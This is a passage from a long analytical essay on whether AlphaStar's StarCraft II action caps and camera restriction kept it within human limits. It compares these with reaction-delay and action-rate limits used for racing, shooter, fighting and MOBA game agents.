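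For the games against MaNa, the third premise is likely but unproven. Control almost certainly decided the fourth game and probably some others. Korzekwa reaches roughly the same verdict but warns that the question is harder than many critics thought. The evidence from the games against TLO is too thin to support a conclusion. DeepMind's claim that click rate was not responsible has the least support, because it rested on averages that hid the bursts and on a camera-agent comparison that did not test the effect of speed.

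### Why the cap allowed it

AlphaStar fought faster than people while obeying a cap that DeepMind had based on human statistics. Korzekwa's figures suggest this happened because the cap allowed 600 actions a minute over five seconds, while professionals reach 550 to 600 mostly when they are not fighting. In the second game, MaNa had a burst of 615 while not fighting, which would have exceeded the cap.

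A professional can order a batch of workers very quickly but can't act that fast in a battle, where each command needs a fresh decision and a careful click. AlphaStar could keep up that speed in battle because every action was equally easy for it. A limit that was realistic for a person ordering workers therefore allowed AlphaStar superhuman control in combat.

A cap based on professionals' combat peaks would have been much lower. A limit of 450 actions a minute over five seconds, the top of the range that no professional clearly exceeded, would have ruled out AlphaStar's six fastest bursts. A limit of 350 would have ruled out all 14 bursts that Korzekwa found above 400. These figures assume that Korzekwa's tool counted actions the same way DeepMind did for its cap. If one agent action appeared in the replays as two or three, DeepMind would have needed an even lower cap.

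DeepMind never published the statistics behind its limits, so this diagnosis is an inference from how closely the numbers match. DeepMind could also have loosened the cap by confusing agent actions with the game's own action count, and it may have made both mistakes. Either would be easy to make in good faith. Pietikäinen's suspicion that DeepMind knew its limits had failed may be correct, but the replays contain no evidence of it.

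Irpan thinks people were so angry because DeepMind had said that AlphaStar acted within human limits, and viewers took that as a promise that it would not do things humans can't. Irpan suspects nobody would have minded if it had openly used thousands of actions a minute from the start. For the final version, Vinyals and colleagues chose limits that kept AlphaStar's peak actions per minute substantially below that of human players.

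## What happened when AlphaStar's limits were tightened

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind entered a new version of AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service. This version could take 22 actions in five seconds, down from 50, and had to move a camera to see enemy units in detail. If the December agents had won mainly through superhuman control, an agent under these limits should have done much worse against good players. Comparing the versions doesn't isolate the effect of the limits, because the new one had also trained for 44 days instead of 14 and played three races instead of one.

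### The Battle.net games

DeepMind tested three snapshots of the agent for each race: one that had only imitated human games, one from 27 days into league training, and the final one. Vinyals and colleagues report that these played 30, 60 and 30 games per race, respectively. Battle.net chose the opponents, and AlphaStar did not know who they were. It played on only four of the seven maps in rotation, because Blizzard had changed the rotation a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain the agent. Human players can also rule out up to three maps.

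DeepMind stopped testing the middle snapshot while its rating was still rising, because its anonymity had broken down after 50 games. To keep the final version anonymous, DeepMind spread its games over several accounts and calculated the ratings itself. It used Blizzard's formula, in which a player rated r has a chance of Φ((r − s)/568) of beating a player rated s, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. DeepMind chose the rating that made AlphaStar's actual results most likely. As a check, it applied the same method to TLO's last 200 matches and got 6,334, close to Battle.net's own average of 6,336.

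The last column of the table uses the formula to estimate how often each agent would beat a player with TLO's rating.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Expected wins against a player rated 6,334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 19% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, and together they placed AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The snapshot trained only to imitate people had an average rating of 3,699.

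With only thirty games, each rating has a standard error of roughly 130 to 150 points under Blizzard's formula. The Protoss agent was therefore probably stronger than the Zerg one, but the Terran agent's place between them is uncertain.

These ratings also cast doubt on the internal leaderboard DeepMind had used in January. On that leaderboard, a camera agent with about a week of training had scored higher than DeepMind's estimates for TLO and MaNa, but on Battle.net, agents with six weeks of training all scored below TLO. Either the tighter cap and the extra races and maps made the task much harder, or the leaderboard had overestimated how well AlphaStar would do against people.

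Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the Battle.net games did not test how AlphaStar would cope with an opponent who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. MaNa had beaten the January prototype after doing that.

### How fast the new version played

DeepMind published the game's count of effective actions per minute (EPM) for AlphaStar and human players. The 99.9th percentile is the rate they exceeded only 0.1 per cent of the time.

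| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than people but slightly more effective actions per minute (EPM) for every race, because it wasted fewer clicks. About 91 per cent of its actions as Terran and Protoss counted as effective, and 81 per cent as Zerg, compared with 65 to 71 per cent for people.

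AlphaStar's peak action rates were well below human peaks, which DeepMind cited as evidence that the limits were fair. But this comparison has the same weakness as the December cap. Korzekwa found that professionals peak mostly outside combat, so an agent could stay below human peaks overall and still act faster in combat than any human.

The cap works out at 264 actions a minute. This matches the 200 to 350 APM that professionals usually reach at their fastest in combat only if most of AlphaStar's actions are simple ones that the game counts once. The game can count one agent action as three, and AlphaStar would have had to be limited to nine such actions in five seconds to stay within 350 APM.

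In practice, AlphaStar rarely played that fast. As Protoss, it exceeded 503 EPM for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about three seconds in five ten-minute games. In the five December games against MaNa, Korzekwa found six bursts above 500 APM, lasting at least 30 seconds in total. Korzekwa's tool counts actions differently from the game, and the three-second estimate assumes that DeepMind sampled playing time evenly, but a tenfold drop is hard to explain by counting alone. The new limits probably made very fast bursts rare but did not rule them out.

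### What professionals thought of it

In a statement included in the paper, TLO wrote that the limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the agent in the January show match. He thought it was better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that it no longer threw the game off balance with unrealistic abilities. Its control did not feel superhuman to him, "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve".

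TLO had played against the December version, so he was well placed to judge the change. But he had also helped design the limits and was an author of the paper, so his approval is not an independent review. His standard was also generous, because a person might theoretically manage one perfect fight, while AlphaStar could control its units with the same precision in every fight.

DeepMind also quoted two other professionals, both advisers to the project. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said AlphaStar had the speed and reflexes of the best professionals but a style entirely its own. MaNa thought the caps and the camera now made the games compelling, although he could still spot weaknesses.

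Some of those weaknesses were obvious to spectators. In one game, the middle snapshot played Terran and trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can lift off and fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one and immediately started rebuilding it in the same place. Players who studied the replays also thought it was poor at blocking the entrance to its base, dealing with flying armies and switching to stronger units late in the game.

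### The BlizzCon games

DeepMind let visitors play against AlphaStar at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in Anaheim, California, on 1 and 2 November 2019. Mamiit (2019), in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, reports that the camera restriction and the action cap were still in place.

AlphaStar won four of its five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. It won three as Protoss and one as Zerg, and lost as Terran. One observer thought two of the wins were very close. The observer credited the Protoss wins to excellent production and unit control, including several Disruptor attacks at once, which people find extremely hard to manage during a battle. In the observer's view, this made up for some poor decisions, such as leaving gaps between buildings that Zerg units could run through. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited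 to stopping an early attack even after Serral's late-game army had started destroying them.

If this account is right, precise control was still covering for weaker strategy, even under the tighter cap.

The result is weak evidence of who was the better player. Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment. Another player won seven out of ten games in the same conditions and seemed to have worked out how to beat AlphaStar by the end. DeepMind never arranged a longer match under tournament conditions. David Silver told the BBC that the lab might stop there and not try to reach the level of the very best players.

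### Training with tighter and looser caps

DeepMind also tested the cap directly through *ablations*, experiments that change one component of a system at a time. It trained separate agents that differed only in how many actions they could take. Vinyals and colleagues rated each agent on the Elo scale, also used in chess, over 11,000 games against a fixed set of other AlphaStar agents. These ratings are not comparable with the Battle.net ones.

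The last column of the table converts the ratings into expected wins against the agent with the normal cap, using the standard Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is how many points an agent trails by.

| Cap, relative to the normal one | Actions in five seconds | Elo rating | Expected wins against the normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | About 0% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 33% |
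| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No cap | About 111, at one per game step | 1,392 | 30% |

The paper prints a flatter version of the formula, which would give the uncapped agent 41 per cent instead of 30. Under both versions, the uncapped agent was weaker than the capped one.

Halving the cap made almost no difference. Even an agent limited to about one action a second would win a third of its games against one with the normal cap. AlphaStar evidently did not need all 22 actions the cap allowed to play well against other AlphaStar agents.

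Surprisingly, the agents with looser caps were weaker. An agent with no cap can still choose to act slowly, so it can use every strategy available to a capped agent. With unlimited training, it should end up at least as strong. The extra speed must therefore have made learning harder or made the agent learn the wrong things for this test.

Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent more of their training refining their micro and less learning diverse strategies. This is plausible because an agent that can win fights by moving each soldier perfectly is rewarded immediately for improving at that, and gets less reward for trying a new plan, which will usually lose at first.

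The amount of training may also have affected the result. Each agent trained for ten billion steps, where a step is one observation and one action. An agent that acts more often uses more steps per game, so it may have completed fewer games in training. Training was also much shorter than in the main run, which lasted 44 days. Each agent's learning system in that run processed about 50,000 steps a second, and at that rate ten billion steps take a little over two days. With 44 days of training, the faster agents might have matched or outperformed the slower ones.

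The choice of opponents could also have put the faster agents at a disadvantage. They had trained against equally fast copies of themselves, but DeepMind tested them against agents from the normal league. Their training may have prepared them well for fast fights but badly for the wider range of strategies in the test.

The result may also not apply to other maps or races, because DeepMind tested only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Zerg and Terran have different units, so speed may matter more or less for them. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so luck in the test games can explain a gap of four points but not one of 148. However, the chart gives only one rating for each cap, and two training runs with identical settings can produce agents of different strength.

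Most importantly, none of the test opponents was human. The other agents also had perfect aim, so they could answer a fast, precise attack with precise control of their own. Extra speed may help much more against people, who lack that precision. The experiment shows that DeepMind could train a strong agent without a loose cap, but not that the loose cap was useless to AlphaStar in December.

### Training with and without the camera

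To measure the effect of the camera, DeepMind compared how often two agents, both trained only to imitate human games, beat the "elite" bot that comes with StarCraft II. The agent without a camera won 96 per cent of its games and the agent with one won 87 per cent, so the camera roughly tripled the loss rate.

By the standard Elo formula, this is a difference of about 220 points, more than the gap between the normal cap and no cap. But the two experiments used different kinds of agents and opponents, so they do not show that the camera mattered more than the cap. The difference might have been smaller if the camera agent had learned to manage its attention better through reinforcement learning, or larger against stronger opponents, who attack in several places at once.

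Despite DeepMind's more reassuring comparison in January, this experiment suggests that the camera was a real handicap, at least before reinforcement learning.

### Did copied clicks force DeepMind to loosen the cap?

Aleksi Pietikäinen had offered an explanation for the loose December cap. According to Boing Boing's summary, AlphaStar learned from recorded human games and picked up people's habit of making unnecessary clicks. Under a strict cap, these clicks would have used up actions it needed to play well, so DeepMind had to loosen the cap. AlphaStar then learned to use the extra actions for superhuman bursts in combat.

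The first part of this is true. AlphaStar did copy redundant clicks from human replays, and the penalty for departing from the imitation stage during reinforcement learning explains why the habit could last. The size of the penalty depended on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL divergence = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the imitating agent would choose action a, q(a) is the probability that the current agent would, and the sum covers all possible actions.

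Suppose that in a quiet moment, the imitating agent would repeat a move order half the time and wait the other half. If the current agent repeats the order 40 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.02. At 10 per cent it is 0.51, and at 1 per cent it is 1.61. The penalty for divergence is therefore tiny if the agent cuts back a little on a useless habit, but large if it drops the habit completely. Since a useless click in a quiet moment rarely loses a game, dropping the habit is unlikely to improve results enough to offset the penalty.

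AlphaStar kept other harmless habits in the same way. One viewer noticed that the ladder version destroyed small objects on the ground outside its base. People clear these away to avoid clicking on them by mistake during a battle, but AlphaStar could not make that mistake.

DeepMind also had a good reason to keep the penalty. In the ablations, an agent that started from human play but had no penalty reached an Elo rating of 1,020. Adding the penalty raised this to 1,400, and rewarding the agent for following build orders from human games raised it to 1,540. An agent trained without human data reached 149. Silver said in January 2019 that the earlier agents had trained with a similar penalty, so Pietikäinen was right that they could not easily unlearn what they had copied.

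The second part of the hypothesis, that this forced DeepMind to allow more actions, does not fit the later results well. If useless clicks had been crowding out useful ones, loosening the cap should have made the agent stronger and halving it should have made the agent weaker, but neither happened. DeepMind also tested various caps on the agent that only imitated people, which still had all its copied habits, and found that the limit of 22 actions did not affect its performance.

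The new cap did not count duplicate actions, which supports Pietikäinen's argument, since DeepMind may have added this exemption because copied clicks had been a problem under a stricter count. If so, the exemption solved the problem without allowing faster bursts of different commands, so copied clicks did not make a loose cap necessary.

The evidence is indirect, because DeepMind published no test of the December agents under a tighter cap. DeepMind may have tried a tighter cap, seen the agents struggle and loosened it, as Pietikäinen suspected. But a cap based on the peak action rates that humans reach outside combat would have been too loose even if the agents had never struggled.

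## How limits were set for other game-playing agents

DeepMind's experiments with AlphaStar varied the action cap and the camera, so they did not show how much fast reactions help an agent. Developers of agents for other games have tested this more directly by adding a delay and changing nothing else. Some agents played just as well with the delay, while others lost most of their skill, depending largely on the game and on whether the agent had trained with the delay.

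### Slowing an agent after training

Gran Turismo Sport is a realistic driving game for the PlayStation 4. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive alone on a track. It beat the best lap of every player in a set of more than 50,000. The agent reacted in about 4 milliseconds, compared with roughly 200 for a person. The researchers then delayed its responses without retraining it.

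| Added delay | Time lost per lap | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 ms | Almost none | Still faster than every human |
| 50 ms | 0.3 s | As fast as the ten best humans |
| 100 ms | 1.4 s | Braked too late for the sharpest bend and hit the wall |
| 150 ms | More than 6 s | Often hit the edge of the track |

A delay of 150 milliseconds slowed the agent from a record-breaking lap of about 76 seconds to roughly the median player's best of 82.

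At 200 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 8 metres in 150 milliseconds, so an agent with that much added delay brakes about 8 metres too late if it brakes at its usual moment. People drive this track well with an even longer delay because they learned to drive with it. Fuchs and colleagues thought that training the agent with the delay might solve the problem. They did not consider a human-like delay necessary for a fair comparison, because they saw slow reactions as a feature of human drivers, not part of the challenge of racing.

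DeepMind had already run a similar test on an agent that played capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and players can send opponents back to base by shooting them. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) found that the agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, and people after 559. The agents hit with 80 per cent of their shots and people with 48 per cent.

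The researchers then impaired the agents' shooting, again without retraining them. Against a team of scripted bots, agents with human accuracy still won more often than people did, although their average lead in flags was about the same. The agents' win rate was unaffected when their average time to a successful tag rose to 375 milliseconds, but it fell to 85 per cent at 448 milliseconds.

This was a less strict test than the one in Gran Turismo, because the agents could still see, turn and run without extra delay. People took 627 milliseconds on average to make a successful tag, so even the agents that took 448 milliseconds were much faster.

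### Training with the delay

Tests of Sony's next driving agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, confirmed that training with a delay can make up for it. Sophy normally reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions lapped faster than any human on Lago Maggiore, the track where Sophy's usual margin over people was smallest.

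Sophy and the earlier agent differed in other ways too. Retraining would still help a lot, because the track does not change while the agent waits and the agent can learn to brake a little sooner. Sophy also received a description of roughly the next six seconds of track, far more than it needed to make up for a quarter-second delay.

The delay tests covered only solo laps. Against other cars, Sophy also had to respond to drivers who might brake or change direction at any moment. Reacting several times faster than its opponents did not guarantee success there either. In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52, after Sony improved its training and enlarged its network.

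DeepMind later trained capture-the-flag agents with a delay of 267 milliseconds. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag* that strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, and intermediate players 12 per cent. People whose job was to look for weaknesses did best, winning 30 per cent. In the earlier study, two professional game testers with 12 hours of practice won 25 per cent of their games against agents without the delay. If the conditions were similar, the delay had very little effect on the agents' performance.

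The delayed agents tagged about as many opponents as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. This suggests that they won more through movement and teamwork than through shooting. The result is better evidence that the agents made good decisions than DeepMind had for AlphaStar in January 2019, because the delay removed much of the agents' speed advantage.

The original agents took 258 milliseconds to turn, aim and fire. Adding the 267-millisecond delay gives a total of about 525 milliseconds, close to the 559 that people needed to fire at a new opponent. The same delay would be a weaker limit on AlphaStar, which could hit any unit with a single command and spent no time aiming.

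### Fighting games

Delay hurt performance much more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast Nintendo fighting game. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds. The researchers trained fairly strong agents with added delays of two or four frames, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds. They suspected that the delay made it harder for the agent to learn which of its actions had earned a reward.

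*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) tested the effect of delaying agents' actions. Each action joined a queue and took effect a fixed number of steps later. Delays of up to 333 milliseconds lowered the agents' scores in five of six Atari games and had mixed results in the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man. In Melee, delays of 50 to 250 milliseconds made agents learn more slowly and finish with much lower scores after a day of training against the game's built-in opponent.

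A delayed agent has to choose a move without knowing what the situation will be when the move happens. A Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or lying stunned, and the best move depends heavily on which one. People partly overcome their delay by anticipating where moving objects will be, which is how they return a tennis serve.

Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent a similar ability. A second network took the last observation and the queued actions, and predicted step by step what the game would look like when the next action took effect. They then trained three agents with the same four-step delay against one another. The agent that predicted all four steps beat those that predicted two or none by a wide margin.

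They also tested agents against Professor Pro, the best Melee player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world.

| Delay | Predicts the full delay? | Training | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | No | 7 days | Lost 0–6 |
| 200 ms | Yes | 3 days | Lost 3–5 |
| 233 ms | Yes | 10 days | Lost 2–5 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be luck. If prediction made no difference, all three wins would still fall in the second row about 15 per cent of the time. The matches between agents are stronger evidence that prediction helps.

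Melee agents without a human-like delay had already beaten professionals, so the delay probably kept these agents from being superhuman. But they had trained for only a few days, and Firoiu and colleagues expected more work to produce superhuman agents with human reactions. Prediction also takes computing time, and with a delay of nine steps, or 300 milliseconds, their agent could no longer run fast enough to play a person.

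An agent for duels in the online game Blade & Soul did better under a similar limit. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the agent's developers added an average delay of 230 milliseconds to match professional players' average reaction time. Both sides used the same type of character with the same skills. Against professionals, an aggressive version of the agent won 11 duels and lost 1, a balanced version won 5 and lost 7, and a defensive version won 5 and lost 5.

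All three versions had the same delay, so the aggressive version's better record must have come from its style or from luck. Constant attacks force the opponent to keep reacting, which may favour an agent whose reactions never slow down. If so, a delay that makes a cautious agent a fair opponent could be too short for an aggressive one.

### How often agents act

The racing agent Sophy sent ten commands a second, and Wurman and colleagues found no substantial gain from higher rates, up to 60 a second. A car takes time to respond to its steering and brakes, so extra commands made little difference.

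Firoiu and colleagues noted that an agent acting on every second frame takes 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. They suggested that an agent able to act less often might learn better, because the credit for each reward would be spread over fewer actions. A year later, DeepMind found that AlphaStar agents with looser caps on their action rate were weaker. Having to spread credit over more actions may be part of the reason.

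Tencent built several agents for Honor of Kings, a mobile game in the same genre as Dota 2. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for one-on-one games that chose an action every 133 milliseconds, which its developers considered roughly equal to the response time of top amateurs. This figure is the time between actions, not the agent's reaction time. Human reaction time is usually about twice as long.

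Tencent's developers trained an agent to play five-a-side games using recordings of the top 1 per cent of players. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020) gives the agent's total reaction time as 188 milliseconds, which includes a 133-millisecond delay the developers set before the agent observed the game and 55 milliseconds for computing and sending the response. This is slightly faster than OpenAI Five's average of 217 milliseconds.

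Tencent did nothing to control the action rate of its StarCraft II agent. The agent, described in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), played Zerg and learned first from about 310,000 human games and then by playing other agents. In its matches against people, it averaged 202 APM and peaked at 553, less than half the peak of the final AlphaStar as Zerg. It beat a player from the Diamond league 5–0, and two from the stronger Master league 5–0 and 4–1.

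TStarBot-X's pace supports DeepMind's view that agents learn to play at a human pace from human games, but it doesn't show that they stay within human limits in a fight. The agent did not have to move a camera, and its peak of 461 effective actions a minute is high for a person in combat, although Han and colleagues do not report whether it was fighting at the time.

Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, proposed limiting effective actions over short windows, for example to 15 in any five seconds, or 180 a minute. TStarBot-X averaged 168 a minute, so it would stay within this limit most of the time, but a five-second burst at its peak rate would contain 38 effective actions. Liu proposed this because players with the same APM can differ in how many effective actions they take. At one moment in a ladder replay, AlphaStar's opponent had an APM of 461 but an EPM of only 48, while AlphaStar's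 APM and EPM were both 221.

Liu also estimated that, excluding camera movements, AlphaStar's effective commands outnumbered its opponents' by 58 per cent when it played Protoss on the ladder. This whole-game average suggests that the ladder cap still let AlphaStar take more useful actions than its human opponents.

### Limits on movement and sight

Fuchs and colleagues also limited how far their driving agent could turn the wheel in one frame. They used a real steering wheel and pedals made for the game to estimate the largest change a person can make in that time, then capped the agent's steering at 0.03 radians per frame. At 60 frames a second, the agent needed at least 0.58 seconds to turn from full left to full right. Each pedal could move through at most 80 per cent of its range in a frame.

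These caps limit the speed of a physical movement, which a count of commands doesn't measure. The researchers imposed them only after training, yet they had no significant effect on lap times. The agent evidently gained little from movements that a human hand couldn't make, probably because jerky steering makes a car slide and lose speed.

The capture-the-flag agents played from the screen, through a simulated game controller. They saw an 84 by 84 pixel picture and could turn only in a few fixed steps, which made distant opponents hard to hit. Only 0.5 per cent of their tags were at long range, compared with 17 per cent for people. At short range they were still far more accurate than people. Making an agent use a screen and a controller therefore doesn't give it human precision, and coarse controls can make it less precise than people in one situation and more precise in another.

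Playing from images can also add an unplanned delay. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the device that captured the game's video delivered each picture 67 milliseconds late. The developers kept the delay because they thought it fair, given how quickly people perceive things. It was only about a third of the 200 milliseconds that Fuchs and colleagues give for a human driver.

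More recent agents have taken on harder tasks from images. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) moved from solo laps to races against other cars, and compared its agent with Sophy and a human champion. *MOBA-VL* (2026) described an agent that plays Honor of Kings through a Windows program, which carries out the actions chosen by a model on a remote server. The model trained on more than 2,000 minutes of play, some of it from livestreams that a second model had labelled with the players' likely actions.

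A setup like this has a delay because every decision needs a trip to the server and back. But the delay depends on the connection and the size of the model, and faster equipment would shorten it. A developer who wants human-like reactions would have to measure the total delay and add any more needed to match human reaction time.

### The League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match in 2026 between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team in League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. Under the terms in his post, which *TLoL* (2025) reproduces, Grok could see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no more detail than a person with 20/20 vision would see, and it could not react or click faster than a human.

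Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) described the second condition as a limit to average human abilities, which would be much stricter than Musk's wording. "No faster than human" could allow any speed up to that of the fastest person ever measured, and a professional may click far faster than an average player. Musk's post also gave no time window for the click rate, so it was unclear whether Grok could save up clicks for a fight, as AlphaStar had.

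With the camera, Grok would not receive the exact health values and positions that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five received from their games. It could still see the whole monitor sharply at once, which no person can do, and Musk's conditions set no limit on its precision.

The South Korean team T1 accepted the challenge, and Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, offered to discuss it. Sheep Esports reported that most people expected T1 to win. The former professional player Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he ever lost to Grok. The date and detailed rules were undecided when Musk proposed the match. No result appears to have been published by early December 2026, the last month of Musk's target year.

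### Which games depend most on speed

Agents in several games stayed strong with a delay of 200 milliseconds or more. The table compares their best-documented results against people.

| Game | Added delay | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo Sport, solo laps | 250 ms | Best recorded lap times | The agent was faster |
| Quake III, capture the flag | 267 ms | Strong players | People won 21% of games |
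| Blade & Soul | 230 ms on average | Professionals | The agent won 21 of 34 duels |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | 200 ms, with prediction | The world's 41st-ranked player | The agent won 3 of 8 games |

A delay harms an agent's play most when something important can change unpredictably before its action takes effect. Almost nothing changes unpredictably on an empty race track. In capture the flag, an opponent may suddenly appear, but a quarter-second delay rarely matters for finding routes, guarding a base and following teammates, which make up much of the game.

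In a fighting game, the reaction delay can be as long as the time an attack takes to hit. Some attacks by Captain Falcon, a popular Melee character, take about 15 frames, or 250 milliseconds, before they can hit. An opponent who reacts in 33 milliseconds has 13 frames left to dodge. At 200 milliseconds, only three frames remain, and at 250 there are none, so the opponent has to guess what is coming. A 50-millisecond difference in reaction time can therefore determine whether a player can respond to an attack at all, while a racing agent can make up for the delay by braking earlier.

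Dota 2 and League of Legends probably fall between these extremes. Most decisions about where to go and what to buy can wait a quarter of a second, but some fights are decided by a single instant response, like the Hex that stopped Axe. StarCraft II depends more on how fast a player issues commands, which a reaction delay alone would not limit.

The comparison is rough because the human opponents ranged from volunteers to professionals and the agents had very different amounts of training. Blade & Soul is also a fighting game, yet its agent won more often than it lost against professionals. To measure how much a game depends on speed, researchers would need to train the same kind of agent with several delays and test each version against many people.

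Tencent has shown that tests on this scale are possible. Over five days in May 2020, top-ranked Honor of Kings players played 642,047 matches against its agent in the public version of the game, according to *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Splitting a tenth of those matches between two versions of the agent with different delays would have measured the difference in their win rates to within about one percentage point.

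## What it would take to keep an agent within human physical limits

The limits on AlphaStar's ladder games satisfied the professionals who had advised DeepMind on them, but they did not guarantee that the agent would never do something a person couldn't. Designers slow agents down for several reasons, and a limit that works for one can be useless for another.

### Four aims of a limit

A designer may want to make the contest fair, test the agent's decisions rather than its speed, produce play that people can learn from, or be sure that the agent does nothing a human could not.

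Whether people accept a contest as fair depends partly on what its organisers say about it. Irpan argued that people were angry about AlphaStar because DeepMind had implied it would play like a human, even though DeepMind's actual statements were true. Young also objected to DeepMind's claims about human-like restrictions, but not to the match conditions, even though they favoured the agent.

A rough cap is good enough for a fair contest if everyone knows how imprecise it is. If Irpan is right, DeepMind could have avoided much of the anger by describing its cap as at most 50 commands in five seconds, without comparing it to human limits.

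Some researchers think complete fairness is impossible. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, point out that people disputed the fairness of human–machine matches even in chess, where fast hands hardly matter. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov said that the machine felt no fear and needed no rest, and argued that he should have been able to study its earlier games. But Canaan and colleagues ask whether a game can show that an AI has human-level intelligence, a much broader question than whether a match was fair. *When Are We Done with Games?* proposes a narrower standard that treats each competitor as a black box and considers only how it perceives the game and acts.

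Even by this narrower standard, the agents had advantages that human competitions forbid. Organisers have disqualified players for using a mouse programmed to perform several actions with one press. Canaan and colleagues cite an article that described OpenAI Five as playing "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". AlphaStar's combined commands worked much like a button on such a mouse.

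Fairness doesn't matter when the goal is to test an agent's decisions. In the LessWrong discussion of Korzekwa's article, one commenter called the whole debate about fairness misguided, because the purpose of a cap is to remove a confounding factor from a measurement. Another thought that designers don't need to find the exact human level for this, because they can estimate it and deliberately set the limit a little lower. A loss under such a limit would show much less than a win, since either bad decisions or the handicap could have caused it.

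David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, gives a related reason in a 2020 master's thesis on human-like constraints. Choi treats fairness as a proxy for whether researchers are working on the right problem. Without a time limit, chess becomes a much simpler brute-force search problem. If players have only a microsecond per move, it becomes a test of efficient programming, with almost no room for planning. By the same reasoning, StarCraft without speed limits could become mostly a test of unit control.

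Canaan and colleagues also cite an argument against limiting an agent's advantages. A writer named Huang argued that AlphaStar research is meant to help with complex real-world problems, so it is good that the agent can find a strategy that makes full use of its strengths. This makes sense for a warehouse robot, which should use all the speed it safely can, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how well the agent plans.

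If the aim is to learn from an agent, its strategies have to work for people. TD-Gammon, an IBM program from the early 1990s, changed how experts play several opening rolls in backgammon. Anyone can copy its moves, because moving a checker takes no physical skill. StarCraft players can copy AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers, as MaNa did, but someone who copies its attack with Stalkers against Immortals will probably lose the army. One LessWrong commenter wanted to limit the agent to a very low level of physical skill, so that its new strategies would be useful to people. The limit doesn't have to be perfect, since players can try each strategy and drop the ones they can't carry out.

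Assurance is the hardest aim to meet because even one superhuman fight means missing it. The table compares how well two kinds of cap serve each aim.

| Aim | Rough cap near human level | Cap well below human level |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contest | Yes, if its designers describe it accurately | Yes, though the agent may have a handicap |
| Test of decisions | Only if unit control does not decide the games | Yes, if the agent wins and precision did not decide the games |
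| Play people can learn from | Some strategies | More strategies, but not all |
| Assurance that nothing is superhuman | No | No |

### Why human limits can add up to superhuman play

The argument that a cap cannot provide this assurance uses the idea of a *human envelope*, the set of action sequences that a skilled human could physically produce in the same situation. It has three premises:

1. A cap restricts a few statistics, such as the number of actions in five seconds or the delay before each one.
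2. Many sequences satisfy all of those restrictions and still lie outside the human envelope.
3. An agent trained to win will find such sequences when they help it win.

If all three are true, an agent can obey every limit and still play in ways that no person could.

The second premise holds because people can't reach all their limits at once. A robot athlete that ran as fast as the best sprinter, jumped as high as the best high jumper and threw as far as the best javelin thrower would stay within human limits in every event. It would still win any decathlon easily, because no one person can match all three athletes.

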